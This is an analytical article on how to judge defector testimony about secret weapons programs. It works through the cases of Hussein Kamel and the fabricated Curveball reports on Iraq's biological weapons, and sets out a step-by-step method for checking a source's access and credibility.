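# Reliability of defector testimony about secret weapons programs

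## What defectors can reveal and why their accounts are hard to judge

A defector is a person, such as an official, émigré or asylum seeker, who leaves a state or organisation and gives information about it to an outside party. Governments and international inspectors have learned a great deal from defectors about secret nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but defectors have also badly misled them. After the 1991 Gulf War, defectors and other sources showed US intelligence agencies that Iraq's nuclear weapons program had gone much further than any agency had thought. A decade later, an Iraqi asylum seeker's invented story about mobile biological weapons laboratories became part of the US case for invading Iraq. Both episodes appear in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), a chapter by the WMD Commission, the presidential commission on intelligence failures led by Charles Robb and Laurence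 Silberman.

A defector's account of a secret weapons program is valuable because it describes things investigators cannot easily check, which also makes it hard to judge. Anyone enforcing an international agreement against certain kinds of AI research could face the same problem.

### Iraq's biological weapons program and the inspections

Iraq later said that its government decided in 1974 to acquire biological weapons, but that the first research institute achieved little and closed in 1978. Work resumed in 1985 at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment. In 1989 Iraq began producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, a poison that paralyses the muscles, at a new plant called Al Hakam, and it sped up the program after invading Kuwait in August 1990. This history appears in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), a report by the United Nations Special Commission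 (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programs from 1991 to 1998. UNSCOM warned that the history rested solely on Iraqi declarations it had yet to verify. Iraq eventually declared that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War.

According to a United Nations chronology of the inspections, Iraq accepted a Security Council resolution in April 1991 that required it to disarm, and twelve days later declared that it had no biological weapons program. That August it admitted to some research for "defensive military purposes". It still held to this position in March 1995, when it described a small program with a staff of ten. On 1 July 1995 it admitted to an offensive program but denied putting any agent into a weapon.

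Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had run Iraq's secret weapons programs for long periods. Within ten days of his arrival, Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads. On 22 August, Kamel met UN officials in Amman and told them, among other things, that Iraq had since destroyed its biological weapons. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam the following year.

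According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UNSCOM pulled its inspectors out of Iraq in December 1998, just before several days of US and British air strikes, and they never returned. Iraq had no UN weapons inspectors for almost four years. During that time, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball described mobile units for producing biological agents. The US Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001, and the CIA withdrew them as fabrications in May 2004.

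UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, days before the US-led invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led body that searched for the weapons afterwards, judged in *Biological Warfare* (2004) that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk agent. But it could not document complete destruction. Fragments of up to 25 bombs might have remained undiscovered, and one official had kept some of the program's seed stocks, the cultures from which agents are grown, until 2003. The group found no evidence of mobile production units.

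### Why investigators depend on insiders

An insider is anyone with first-hand knowledge of an organisation's work, whether or not they have left it. The Iraqi program shows why outsiders need insiders, and also how much they can learn without them.

Al Hakam looked like a civilian plant. Iraq maintained that it was only ever meant to make single-cell protein for animal feed, though the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that it had design features such a plant did not need. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq chose protein and biopesticide work as cover for the site in 1991 and greatly expanded the plant between 1992 and 1994, while UNSCOM was operating in the country. Biological weapons work can be disguised this way because the same fermenters can grow a vaccine, a pesticide or anthrax. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites. Thirteen of them were breweries,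 distilleries and dairies, and only five of the 79 were sites it then knew had played a significant part in the weapons program.

The work also needed few people. Iraq said that a staff of eight had made botulinum toxin at one site in 1988 with a single 450-litre fermenter. The Iraq Survey Group judged that a handful of good scientists, with capable technicians and simple equipment, can do most of the work of laying the foundations of a biological weapons program. A satellite is unlikely to detect a group that small.

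Documents might have filled the gap, but Iraq claimed to have destroyed them all in 1991, which UNSCOM never believed. In August 1995, after Kamel left, Iraqi officials directed UNSCOM's chairman to a farm where a locked chicken house held well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear program. Iraq then admitted that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important papers and hand them to the security organisations, reportedly without getting receipts.

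Very few Iraqis knew the whole story. The Iraq Survey Group described the biological program as a secret known to only a handful of leaders. The Iraqi intelligence service ran laboratories in the Baghdad area that UNSCOM and UNMOVIC never learned of. Even the decision to destroy the weapons was closely guarded, and the WMD Commission did not blame US agencies for failing to discover it. An insider is therefore likely to know one part of a program well and the rest by rumour.

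UNSCOM made progress without a defector. Early in 1995 its inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that in 1988 it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than its civilian laboratories could use. This helped force the admission of 1 July, before Kamel fled. But trade records could show only that Iraq had bought the means to grow bacteria in bulk, not whether anyone had loaded the product into a warhead, which Iraq denied until August. Terence Taylor, in *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* (1996), wrote that the scope of the August revelations surprised many, after more than four years of inspections that had turned up little of substance. UNSCOM told the United Nations Security Council that without Iraq's admissions it would have needed long periods of further inspection and inquiry to settle the same questions.

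### How an account reaches the people who use it

Policymakers rarely hear a defector speak. Instead, they read reports that one or more agencies have written. A handler is the officer or agency that meets a source, questions them and passes on what they say. Debriefing is the systematic questioning of a willing source. A liaison service is a foreign intelligence service that shares information, often without giving access to the person it came from. One such service debriefed Curveball but refused to give the Americans direct access to him. It passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the US Defense Department's agency for human sources, which circulated them to analysts.

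Source validation, or vetting, means checking a source's identity, access, motives and freedom from hostile control. Access is the source's opportunity to see or learn what they report. The WMD Commission divided this work between analysts and the officers who collect intelligence. Analysts can judge whether an account is consistent, technically plausible and in keeping with the access the source claims. They can establish, for example, that a described laboratory would work. Only the collecting officers can find out whether the source had that access, test the source's reliability and motives, and make sure that a hostile service is not directing the source.

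### Competence and credibility

In *Assessing the Competence and Credibility of Human Sources of Intelligence Evidence*, Schum and Morris (2007) distinguished a witness's competence from their credibility, which people tend to conflate when they ask whether a witness is "reliable".

Competence concerns what the witness was in a position to know, which depends on both access and the ability to understand what they saw. Iraq planned to use Al Hakam for research, production and storage, and to fill munitions elsewhere. A technician who spent 1990 there could have spoken with authority about fermenters but might have known nothing about bombs. A guard there would have had some access but might not have been able to tell a weapons plant from a feed factory.

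A witness's credibility has three parts. Veracity is whether the witness believes what they are saying. Objectivity is whether that belief came from what they observed rather than what they expected or hoped to find. Observational accuracy depends on the witness's senses and on conditions such as the light, the distance and the time available. A witness can fail on either of the last two without lying. For example, someone who already suspects that a building holds weapons may see a covered truck leave at night and sincerely report a weapons shipment.

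A source's competence and credibility have to be judged separately. In *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, Tecuci and colleagues (2016) call treating competence as evidence of credibility a basic and frequent error in intelligence work. For example, Rihab Taha, who headed Iraq's work on bacterial weapons, claimed that she had kept seed stocks until early 1992 and then destroyed them. Hardly anyone was better placed to know, but her position could not establish whether she was telling the truth, and the Iraq Survey Group found no way to verify her claim.

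The two questions also became confused in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the US agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. It described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The WMD Commission concluded that the word apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but a reader outside the agencies would have taken it as a judgement on the man.

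### Two ways to be wrong

Investigators can believe a false account or dismiss a true one. Curveball is the standard example of the first error. Before his reports arrived, US analysts judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In the October 2002 estimate, they expressed "high confidence" that it had them, largely because of his reports. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on Curveball's reporting before the Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. The case for war also included nuclear and chemical claims, so nobody can say how much he affected the decision. His story continued to mislead analysts after the invasion. When Coalition forces captured two odd-looking trailers, Curveball picked out familiar components from photographs, and in May 2003 the CIA called the trailers probable biological weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group later found that their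 makers had almost certainly built them to generate hydrogen.

Dismissing a true account can leave weapons in place and send inspectors to the wrong sites. UNSCOM designed its monitoring around the production methods Iraq had mastered and the equipment and suppliers it had used. If it had rejected a truthful insider's description of the old program, it would have monitored the wrong equipment. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Biological Agent Exposure*, the United States received intelligence in June 1991 that Iraq had hidden biological bombs and warheads at several named places. UNSCOM never found a hidden filled weapon, so an investigator could reasonably have dismissed the report, but in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had deployed such weapons.

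A failed search is thus weak evidence against a claim and does nothing to support it. In a memorandum on Curveball's mobile units, the CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The analysts seem never to have considered that the units might not exist.

A defector may also truthfully report that a country has no secret weapons program. Before the Iraq war, analysts took signs that Iraq had abandoned its programs as evidence of deception, and they would have responded the same way to a truthful witness who said the weapons were gone. Dismissing that witness would have led to the same mistaken policy as believing a false report that the weapons existed.

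The WMD Commission traced part of the 2002 overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs to analysts' determination not to repeat their underestimate of 1991. Becoming generally more trusting or more suspicious of defectors does not help much, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Only better evidence about the particular account reduces both. The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision it will be used to justify. A doubtful report may easily justify sending inspectors to a site, where a mistake would waste a few days, but be a very poor reason to start a war.

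### The order of work

An investigator can check a defector's account in the following order. Checking early whether the defector had access to the information can rule out a claim before anyone has to judge the source's honesty. Motive comes late because people with selfish reasons for talking often tell the truth.

1. Separate the claims. One account may contain dozens, and a source can be right about a factory and wrong about what became of its product.
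2. Check access. For each claim, establish where the source was at the time and what someone in that job could have seen or heard.
3. Question the source. Ask how they know each thing, and ask for details that a person with their access ought to have.
4. Find independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not trace back to the same person, and work out how far it should change the probability that the claim is true.
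5. Judge motive. Consider what the source stands to gain or lose, and which of the claims that would give them a reason to distort.
6. Check the handlers. Find out what they asked, how they translated and summarised the answers, and which doubts they failed to pass on.

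## Separating the claims in one account: Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel met UN officials in Amman on 22 August 1995 and talked for about three hours about Iraq's nuclear, biological, chemical and missile programs. He made dozens of separate claims. Some were accurate and new, some only confirmed what his listeners already knew, some were guesses, and at least two were false. Anyone who labelled him simply reliable or unreliable would misjudge a large part of what he said.

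Much of what the UN learned that month came from the Iraqi government, which was afraid of what Kamel might say, rather than from Kamel himself. An investigator therefore has to judge the truth of his words separately from the effects of his departure.

### What UNSCOM knew before he fled

People often credit Kamel with exposing Iraq's biological weapons program, but UNSCOM had already helped to force the partial admission of 1 July.

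In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had collected and tried to account for the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. According to FAS, the review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam made biological agents. The following April, UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories, which used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the medium would have lasted almost two centuries, but it was guaranteed for only four or five years. Iraq had also bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils quickly after opening.

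UNSCOM could account for only about 22 of the 39 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the rest to provincial hospitals, where all of it was lost, along with the paperwork, in the riots after the Gulf War. It produced documents to support this and then admitted that officials had "recreated" them. Inspectors also learned that Iraq had bought a dryer that could turn bacteria into particles the right size to spread through the air. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had made biological agents for weapons.

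The admission of 1 July was brief and oral. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), Iraqi officials said that the program had run from April 1986 to September 1990 and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. UNSCOM's experts replied that open questions included whether Iraq had filled any weapons, when the program began and what part other establishments had played. When the experts read Iraq's draft declaration later that month, they noticed that it seemed to consistently leave out whatever might point to filled weapons or to the military. They strongly advised Iraq not to submit it. Iraq went ahead on 4 August, still denying that it had filled any weapons, and Kamel left Baghdad three days later.

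Iraq was still hiding its filled weapons and several other agents and production sites. But saying that Kamel "exposed" the biological program credits him with much that the inspectors had found themselves.

His defection mattered more in areas where UNSCOM thought its work was nearly finished. In June 1995, UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) told the Security Council that the inspectors had "a good overall picture" of Iraq's chemical weapons and had essentially completed their accounting of its long-range missiles. Both judgements were wrong. Iraq had described its work on the nerve agent VX as a laboratory project from April 1987 to September 1988. After he defected that August, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale and had worked on it from May 1985 to December 1990. Iraq had also secretly built engines for Scud-type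 missiles, and to hide this it had claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles instead of the actual 83.

That December, UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) stated that the new information, including that on VX, confirmed what the inspectors had believed for some time. This claim is fair for the biological program but hard to reconcile with what they had written about chemical weapons in June. They conceded more frankly in UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) that Iraq had "very substantially misled" them for four years.

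### How Iraq reacted to his departure

In early August 1995 Iraq threatened to stop cooperating with UNSCOM unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, passed this warning to the Council on 10 August. By then Kamel, his brother and their families had been in Jordan for two days, and Iraq soon reversed its position.

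On 13 August Ekeus received a letter from General Amer Rashid, Iraq's oil minister, who had earlier run its weapons industries. Rashid wrote that Kamel had hidden important information from the inspectors by ordering technicians to keep quiet, and had concealed these orders from Rashid and the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. The next day Aziz withdrew the ultimatum. He also telephoned Ekeus, who was packing for Jordan, and begged him to come to Baghdad first. In the Los Angeles Times article *Regime's Priority Was Blueprints, Not Arsenal, Defector Told U.N.*, Ekeus recalled that Aziz was "almost hysterical". He thought the Iraqis hoped to pre-empt whatever Kamel would tell him.

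Ekeus went to Baghdad. On 17 August Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later Ekeus publicly complained that Iraq had still not handed over any documents. Shortly afterwards, as his team prepared to leave for the airfield, Rashid asked him to stop on the way at what he said was Kamel's farm. There the inspectors found the locked chicken house full of documents. The boxes also held microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some prohibited missile components.

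Iraq's claim that Kamel had hidden the boxes there was weak. According to The Independent, a gardener told an Arabic-speaking member of the UN team that special forces had brought them on 10 August, when Kamel was already in Jordan. Ekeus did not believe the claim and thought Iraq was trying to make Kamel less useful to the UN. Kamel called the claim a joke. His denial would count for little on its own, but the gardener had no obvious reason to contradict his government and good reason to be afraid of doing so.

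The documents had their greatest effect on the chemical weapons investigation. In September inspectors confronted Iraq with what they had found in the boxes, and Iraq admitted to a much larger VX program. Among other things, it admitted making 65 tonnes of choline in 1990, a chemical it used only for VX. That was enough to make about 90 tonnes of the agent. Iraq also kept revising its account of the biological program, and it lowered the number of filled bombs from 166 to 157. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* gives total production of biological agent as 30,165 litres. UNSCOM never managed to verify Iraq's biological declarations as a whole.

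Little of this depended on what Kamel told the UN. Iraq admitted to filled weapons on 17 August and gave up the documents on 20 August, but Ekeus did not question Kamel until 22 August. American, British and Jordanian intelligence officers also questioned him, but Iraq could not be sure what he was telling them. Iraq was reacting to what he knew, and would probably have done much the same if he had refused to speak or had lied to everyone who questioned him.

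Iraq's panic is very weak evidence that Kamel was honest, but it is good evidence that he had access to its secrets, since a government has little reason to hand over half a million pages because of a man who knows nothing. Investigators had to check the new declarations and documents separately, and even where these proved accurate, they did not confirm the other things he said. It is easy to confuse Iraq's disclosures with Kamel's own testimony. FAIR, a US group that monitors the news media, wrote in 2003 that Kamel had left Iraq "carrying crate-loads of secret documents", when in fact an Iraqi general had sent the inspectors to the farm.

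### What he told the UN

Kamel, who had married Saddam Hussein's daughter Raghad, served in the presidential guard and the Republican Guard before taking over the military industries during the war with Iran. He later became minister of industry and ran the Military Industrialisation Corporation, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 war. Ekeus told Clawson and Pipes in a January 1996 interview that Kamel was "a doer more than a policymaker", whose job was to see that other people's decisions were carried out. A man in that position would know what Iraq had built and what he had ordered his staff to do, but he might know less about Saddam's reasons or the science.

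The main record of the interview is UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). Kamel spoke in Arabic, and a man from the Jordanian royal court interpreted. Maurizio Zifferero of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked most of the nuclear questions. Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM took the notes while asking many of the others. The note is therefore an English summary of an interpreter's version of what Kamel said, and its exact wording is weak evidence of his own.

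| What Kamel claimed | His likely access | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical and missile weapons | Direct knowledge of the order, which he said he gave for chemical weapons. Weaker knowledge of how fully others obeyed | Largely true of the weapons Iraq had hidden. The Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one, but could not document complete destruction |
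| Iraq had worked mainly on anthrax, and had filled bombs and a few missile warheads | He oversaw the program but said he could not remember medical terms and had attended no tests | Iraq had admitted to the filled weapons five days earlier. It declared more botulinum toxin than anthrax |
| Iraq had developed its uranium centrifuges at Rashdiya, and named another site, Tuwaitha, to divert attention | Strong, as head of the weapons industries | True. The IAEA already believed it, and Iraq conceded it after he fled |
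| The Special Guards had hidden two Russian missile launchers | Second-hand. He named two other men who knew the location | Unconfirmed. UNSCOM did not include launchers in its 1999 list of priority missile issues |
| Iraq had kept blueprints and microfiches | Strong. He said that staff of his own organisation had taken documents home | True. Inspectors had found such material at the farm two days earlier, and more surfaced in 2003 |
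| Iraq had not begun a crash nuclear project after August 1990 | Very strong. Iraqi scientists said that he had ordered it | False, though he conceded part of the plan |
| Iraq had ended its VX program after the war with Iran | Strong for major decisions | False. UNSCOM concluded that it had continued until December 1990 |
| Iraq had designed an engine for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres | Strong | True. UNSCOM obtained information on such designs in late September |

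Even a short claim may need dividing further. When Kamel said that all the weapons "were destroyed", he was making at least three claims: that he had given the order, that his subordinates had carried it out and that nobody had kept anything back. He knew about the order directly. According to the WMD Commission, Saddam told him to destroy the biological agents in 1991, after UNSCOM's inspections had proved more intrusive than expected. He would have known from reports whether his subordinates had obeyed. But he was a poor witness to whether anything had been kept back. He said the Special Guards were hiding two launchers, but he could not say exactly where. He also could not have known about every vial in a scientist's refrigerator, and one official did keep seed stocks until 2003.

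Kamel gave inconsistent dates for the destruction. He first said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspectors' visits began, then that it had done so before they came, and finally that it had started on the warheads in the month they arrived. His first answer fits the WMD Commission's account best. Confusion about dates after four years, in a conversation through an interpreter, is weak evidence of lying. But UNSCOM needed dates and places to check the claim, and Iraqi officials could not supply them either. They said the order had been oral, and they changed their story about where they had destroyed the warheads. In 1999 UNSCOM reported that the physical remains did not fit Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time. It concluded that Iraq had kept some of them beyond July 1991.

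Tim Dowse, who headed Britain's Assessments Staff from 2003 to 2009, told the Iraq Inquiry that British officials were also unsure whether Kamel was as well placed to know about the destruction of chemical weapons as about the biological program.

His answers on biological weapons added the least. Ekeus began that part of the interview by explaining a diagram of the Iraqi program to him, and Kamel mostly agreed with facts that were already in the questions. Some of the details he volunteered conflict with what Iraq declared. He placed most of the anthrax work at Daura, a vaccine plant near Baghdad, but Iraq declared that Daura had made botulinum toxin and that most of the anthrax came from Al Hakam. UNSCOM had not verified Iraq's version, so the mismatch does not prove Kamel wrong. When Ekeus asked whether Iraq had put a wheat disease into munitions, Kamel replied that he did not remember,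 "but most likely they did", which an investigator should record as a guess.

Kamel was more useful on missiles. He volunteered that an Iraqi engineer had worked on an engine for a range of 3,000 kilometres, and that Iraq had made warheads that separated from the missile in flight. UNSCOM obtained information on both from Iraq at the end of September, five weeks after Kamel had described them. His account may not have prompted the disclosures, because by then UNSCOM also had the documents from the farm. He was less accurate about flight tests. He said that Iraq had never flown a missile with a chemical or biological warhead, though he added that he might have forgotten a chemical test. Iraq admitted in September to three flight tests with chemical warheads.

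Kamel was right about the blueprints, and later events confirmed some of the detail. He said that Mahdi Obeidi, the scientist in charge of the centrifuges, held a lot of information on microfiche, and that people in the weapons industries had been told to take documents home. In 2003 Obeidi gave US officials centrifuge drawings and components that he had buried in his garden in Baghdad.

His most serious false statement concerned the nuclear program. Zifferero told him that, according to the Iraqi government, scientists had orders after August 1990 to start a crash project to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection. They were to use highly enriched uranium fuel from Iraq's French reactor and Russian fuel that needed further enrichment. Kamel answered, "no, not true". He then said that there was already a decision to use the French uranium, but that the centrifuges were not ready.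 He came close to admitting the plan while denying that anyone had acted on it.

The evidence against his denial is strong. Until shortly before it admitted to a crash project, Iraq had told the IAEA that the invasion of Kuwait had brought the work of its atomic energy commission to a virtual halt, according to an IAEA report issued by the United Nations (1995). The admission contradicted that story and made Iraq look worse, so Iraq had little reason to invent the project. In January 1996 Ekeus went further, saying that Iraq had been only months away from a single nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began. How close it came is disputed. The Independent reported that Kamel himself had claimed Iraq was within months of a nuclear device, and that UN officials thought this untrue. The IAEA later accounted for all the reactor fuel, so Iraq had not turned any of it into a bomb. But the project existed,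 and Kamel was better placed than almost anyone to know about it. Admitting to it would have meant admitting to his own part in it.

Kamel called the Iraqi nuclear scientist Khidir Hamza "a professional liar", but he was not always truthful about himself. In September 1995 he told Dean Fischer of *Time* that he had not met any Americans since leaving Iraq. Fischer reported that this was almost certainly untrue, because authoritative sources said Kamel had met CIA officials. An investigator who rejected all of Kamel's testimony for that reason would also have lost what he knew about the missiles and the blueprints.

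The UN officials ended the interview by suggesting another meeting once they had studied the documents from the farm, but Kamel did not stay in Jordan for long. Iraqi exiles did not accept him as a leader, and Ekeus described him as "a man without a future". In February 1996 Saddam promised to forgive him, and Kamel and his brother drove back to Iraq with their families. Armed men met them just after they crossed the border and separated the women and children from the men. Kamel was then killed, so nobody could ask him to explain his contradictions any more. The Iraqi media later reported that members of his own tribe had attacked him and his brother at home and killed them both.

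### How officials used his testimony before the Iraq war

UNSCOM did not publicise Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed the weapons. Its October 1995 report to the Security Council contained two sentences on the interview, ending with the remark that UNSCOM had obtained useful information. The report described the documents from the farm in detail. It also listed Iraq's own claims to have destroyed its weapons, but did not mention that Kamel had said the same.

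Seven years later, US officials were citing his defection as a reason to distrust Iraq and the inspections. FAIR collected their statements:

- In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney used it to argue that the United States often learned more from defectors than from inspectors.
- On 7 October 2002 President George W. Bush said that the defection had forced Iraq to admit to producing more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents. He added that inspectors thought the real amount was two to four times larger, and that this "massive stockpile" had never been accounted for.
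- On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted to making four tons of VX only after the defection led inspectors to documents.
- On 16 February 2003 Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, wrote in the *Chicago Tribune* that information from Kamel had forced Iraq to admit how it had cheated on its nuclear commitments.

None of them mentioned that Kamel had said the weapons were gone. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, also cited him in the House of Commons, according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds*. Newspapers made the same omission. FAIR counted four articles on the *New York Times* opinion pages in four months that cited Kamel to support claims about Iraq's weapons without reporting that he had said they were destroyed.

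Much of what Bush and Powell said was accurate. Iraq had made those admissions because Kamel defected. But the amounts they cited came from Iraq's declarations and documents, and referred to what Iraq had produced before 1991. A listener would naturally have assumed that Kamel supported the claim that Iraq still had the weapons, when he had said it did not.

Officials had good reasons to doubt him on this point. UNSCOM had never been able to verify the destruction. In the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq Is Still a Threat, U.N. Says*, one inspector said that Iraq had destroyed things in a way that made checking difficult, so "We have to assume the worst". Kamel also couldn't say what Iraq had done after August 1995, and the inspectors had left in 1998. But these were reasons to report his claim and explain why it might be wrong. By leaving it out, officials kept the public and the Security Council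 from weighing it.

John Barry, a *Newsweek* reporter who had obtained the UN note, reported the claim in the magazine's issue of 3 March 2003, less than three weeks before the invasion. He wrote that Kamel had told the CIA and British intelligence the same story, and that the inspectors had kept it quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. The CIA's spokesman, Bill Harlow, told Reuters that the report was "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Two days later Glen Rangwala, an academic at Cambridge University, posted a copy of the note online. The note established what Kamel had told the UN, but not what he had told the CIA. Dowse's evidence to the Iraq Inquiry does show, though, that British officials knew of Kamel's claim that the chemical weapons had been destroyed.

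Barry also reported that a military aide who defected with Kamel had backed his account of the destruction. The UN note offers little support for this. The only aide who joined the interview, a Major Ezzeddin, spoke about missile moulds hidden on his farm until 1992 and said he did not know about the launchers.

Ekeus called Kamel "a consummate liar" and his story "absurd". He said Iraq could not have destroyed all its weapons in 1991, because the UN had destroyed large quantities of Iraqi chemical weapons between 1992 and 1994. Scott Ritter, who had led UNSCOM's investigation into the defection, replied that Ekeus was confusing two sets of weapons. Ritter said Kamel was talking about weapons Iraq had hidden from the inspectors and secretly destroyed, not those it had declared and surrendered to the UN.

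The interview supports Ritter's reading. Near the end, Smidovich asked why Iraq had kept some of its missiles and chemical weapons when it had destroyed all its biological ones. Kamel did not object to the question. He answered that missiles and chemical weapons were "real weapons" and that Iraq's main worry was Iran. He could hardly have meant that nothing survived 1991, since he had been in charge of the industries that handed over the declared weapons. Ekeus's office had also been more favorable about him earlier, when its spokesman said in February 1996 that he had given the inspectors "valuable information".

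By late April 2003, with US troops searching Iraq, Ekeus had softened his view. He told the Los Angeles Times that Iraq had not destroyed many of the weapons when Kamel said it had, but that Kamel might have believed what he said. Ekeus expected the searchers to find at most "a few drums or some old artillery shells lying in scrap heaps". He said the Iraqis had cared more about preserving the means of production, which they had written down "in cookbooks and on microfiche". Kamel had told him much the same in Amman.

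## Checking what the source could have known: Curveball

Hussein Kamel had certainly run Iraq's weapons industries, but it was hard to tell how well he knew each part of them. Curveball said he had been an engineer on a single secret project, and nobody outside Iraq could be sure that he had worked on it or that it existed. An investigator can check such a claim by finding out what job the source held, when, where and with whom, and whether the place looked the way the source describes it. Curveball's story failed nearly all of these checks, but the CIA did not have most of the evidence until after the invasion.

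### Who he was and what he claimed

Curveball was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi born in 1968 who had studied chemical engineering at Baghdad University. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), he arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for political asylum. The German authorities sent him to a refugee centre near Nuremberg. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, debriefed him from that winter until September 2001 and refused to let the Americans question him. He told the BND that he had graduated first in his class in 1994, but investigators in Iraq later found that he had come last. The public did not learn his name until November 2007, when CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast it.

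Curveball said that in 1995 the government office he worked for had started a secret program to build mobile factories, because UN inspectors could find fixed ones. By his account, Iraq had made seven, most on road trailers and one on a railway wagon. He said the first had begun producing biological agents in 1997 and two more had followed. The program supposedly used a real agricultural project as cover. That project built plants to sort seed and treat it against fungus, and Curveball said one of them, at Djerf al-Naddaf, had housed a mobile unit. He said he had managed a unit himself and had been at a production site in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

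Accounts differ on how much of this Curveball claimed to have seen. In *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz 2005), five senior BND officials said that the Bush administration and the CIA had repeatedly exaggerated his claims. In December 2003, nearly four years after the first debriefings, the US officer with the main responsibility for his reports told the Senate that Curveball had only designed production facilities and had never claimed that they made biological agents. A month later the Defense HUMINT Service corrected this and described him as the project manager, with intimate knowledge of the program. The officer explained that he had misread some of the reports in his haste, a mistake that matters because nobody can check a source's access without knowing exactly what access the source claims.

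### His job and his dates

In September 2003 CIA analysts interviewed several people who had supervised Curveball at the government office. They learned that the office had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began. His friends and relatives confirmed this, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. According to the blog Musings on Iraq (2011), the office fired him for trying to steal money.

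The engineer's dismissal was probably not faked to hide secret work, though that is conceivable. Saddam's government had fallen five months before these interviews, so his supervisors had no obvious reason to keep up the pretence. They also had no need to dismiss him on paper if, as he claimed, their own office was running the program.

The BND could test part of his story before the war without entering Iraq. At the end of 2000 it found his former boss, Basil Latif, in Dubai, and Latif said that Curveball was lying. Latif was not an ideal witness, because he would have had good reason to deny a real biological weapons program. However, Curveball had also claimed that Latif's son was running a smuggling network for Iraq's weapons programs from England, and British intelligence found that the son was 16. The son's age was better evidence than Latif's denial because it did not depend on anyone's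 honesty. According to Musings on Iraq, after hearing from Latif, the Germans changed their opinion of Curveball and questioned him again.

His dates were harder to check from outside. In the autumn of 2003 his relatives told investigators that he had been out of Iraq for important parts of the period in question. One of them said he had spent long stretches abroad between 1995 and 1999, and according to the family's information, he was outside the country at the time of the 1998 accident. In January 2004 the CIA obtained travel records that confirmed the relatives' account. This independent evidence mattered because relatives can misremember, and these might have wanted to distance themselves from a man whose story had helped to start a war. The analysts who carried out the interviews had already reported in October 2003 that his information was "all false", and most of their colleagues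 agreed after the travel records arrived.

Before the war, the only direct test of whether Curveball had been at the accident was medical. In May 2000, a US Defense Department official on loan to the CIA met him to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. Even a clear sign of exposure would not have shown where or when it happened.

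### The places and the people he named

Before the war, satellite analysts found places that matched the locations Curveball gave, which made him look well informed, but they saw no mobile units at any of them. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) went inside the buildings after the invasion, with mixed results.

| Site | What Curveball placed there | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Djerf al-Naddaf | One unit | A working seed plant. The building had no doors where he described them, and walls blocked the way |
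| Al Ahrar, in the An Numaniyah area | One unit | A working seed plant with doorways too low for trailers of the size he described |
| Tikrit | Two units | A warehouse large enough for trailers, but no false walls. Staff said it had been a plastics factory with no link to the seed project |
| As Suwayrah | One unit | A pesticide store large enough to hide a unit, but with no link to the seed project |
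| Mosul rail yards | One unit on rails | A repair station that could hold railway wagons. Long-serving staff said nobody had used it to hide unusual equipment |
| Huwayjah | One unit | Looters had destroyed the site between May and November 2003 |

Some of these findings are weak evidence. The staff investigators met at Tikrit and As Suwayrah had started work there after the invasion and had no first-hand knowledge of the 1990s. In two of the areas Curveball had named, the investigators also had to choose the most likely site. The low doorways at Al Ahrar are therefore evidence against his account only if the investigators chose the right site. Nobody doubted which site he meant by Djerf al-Naddaf.

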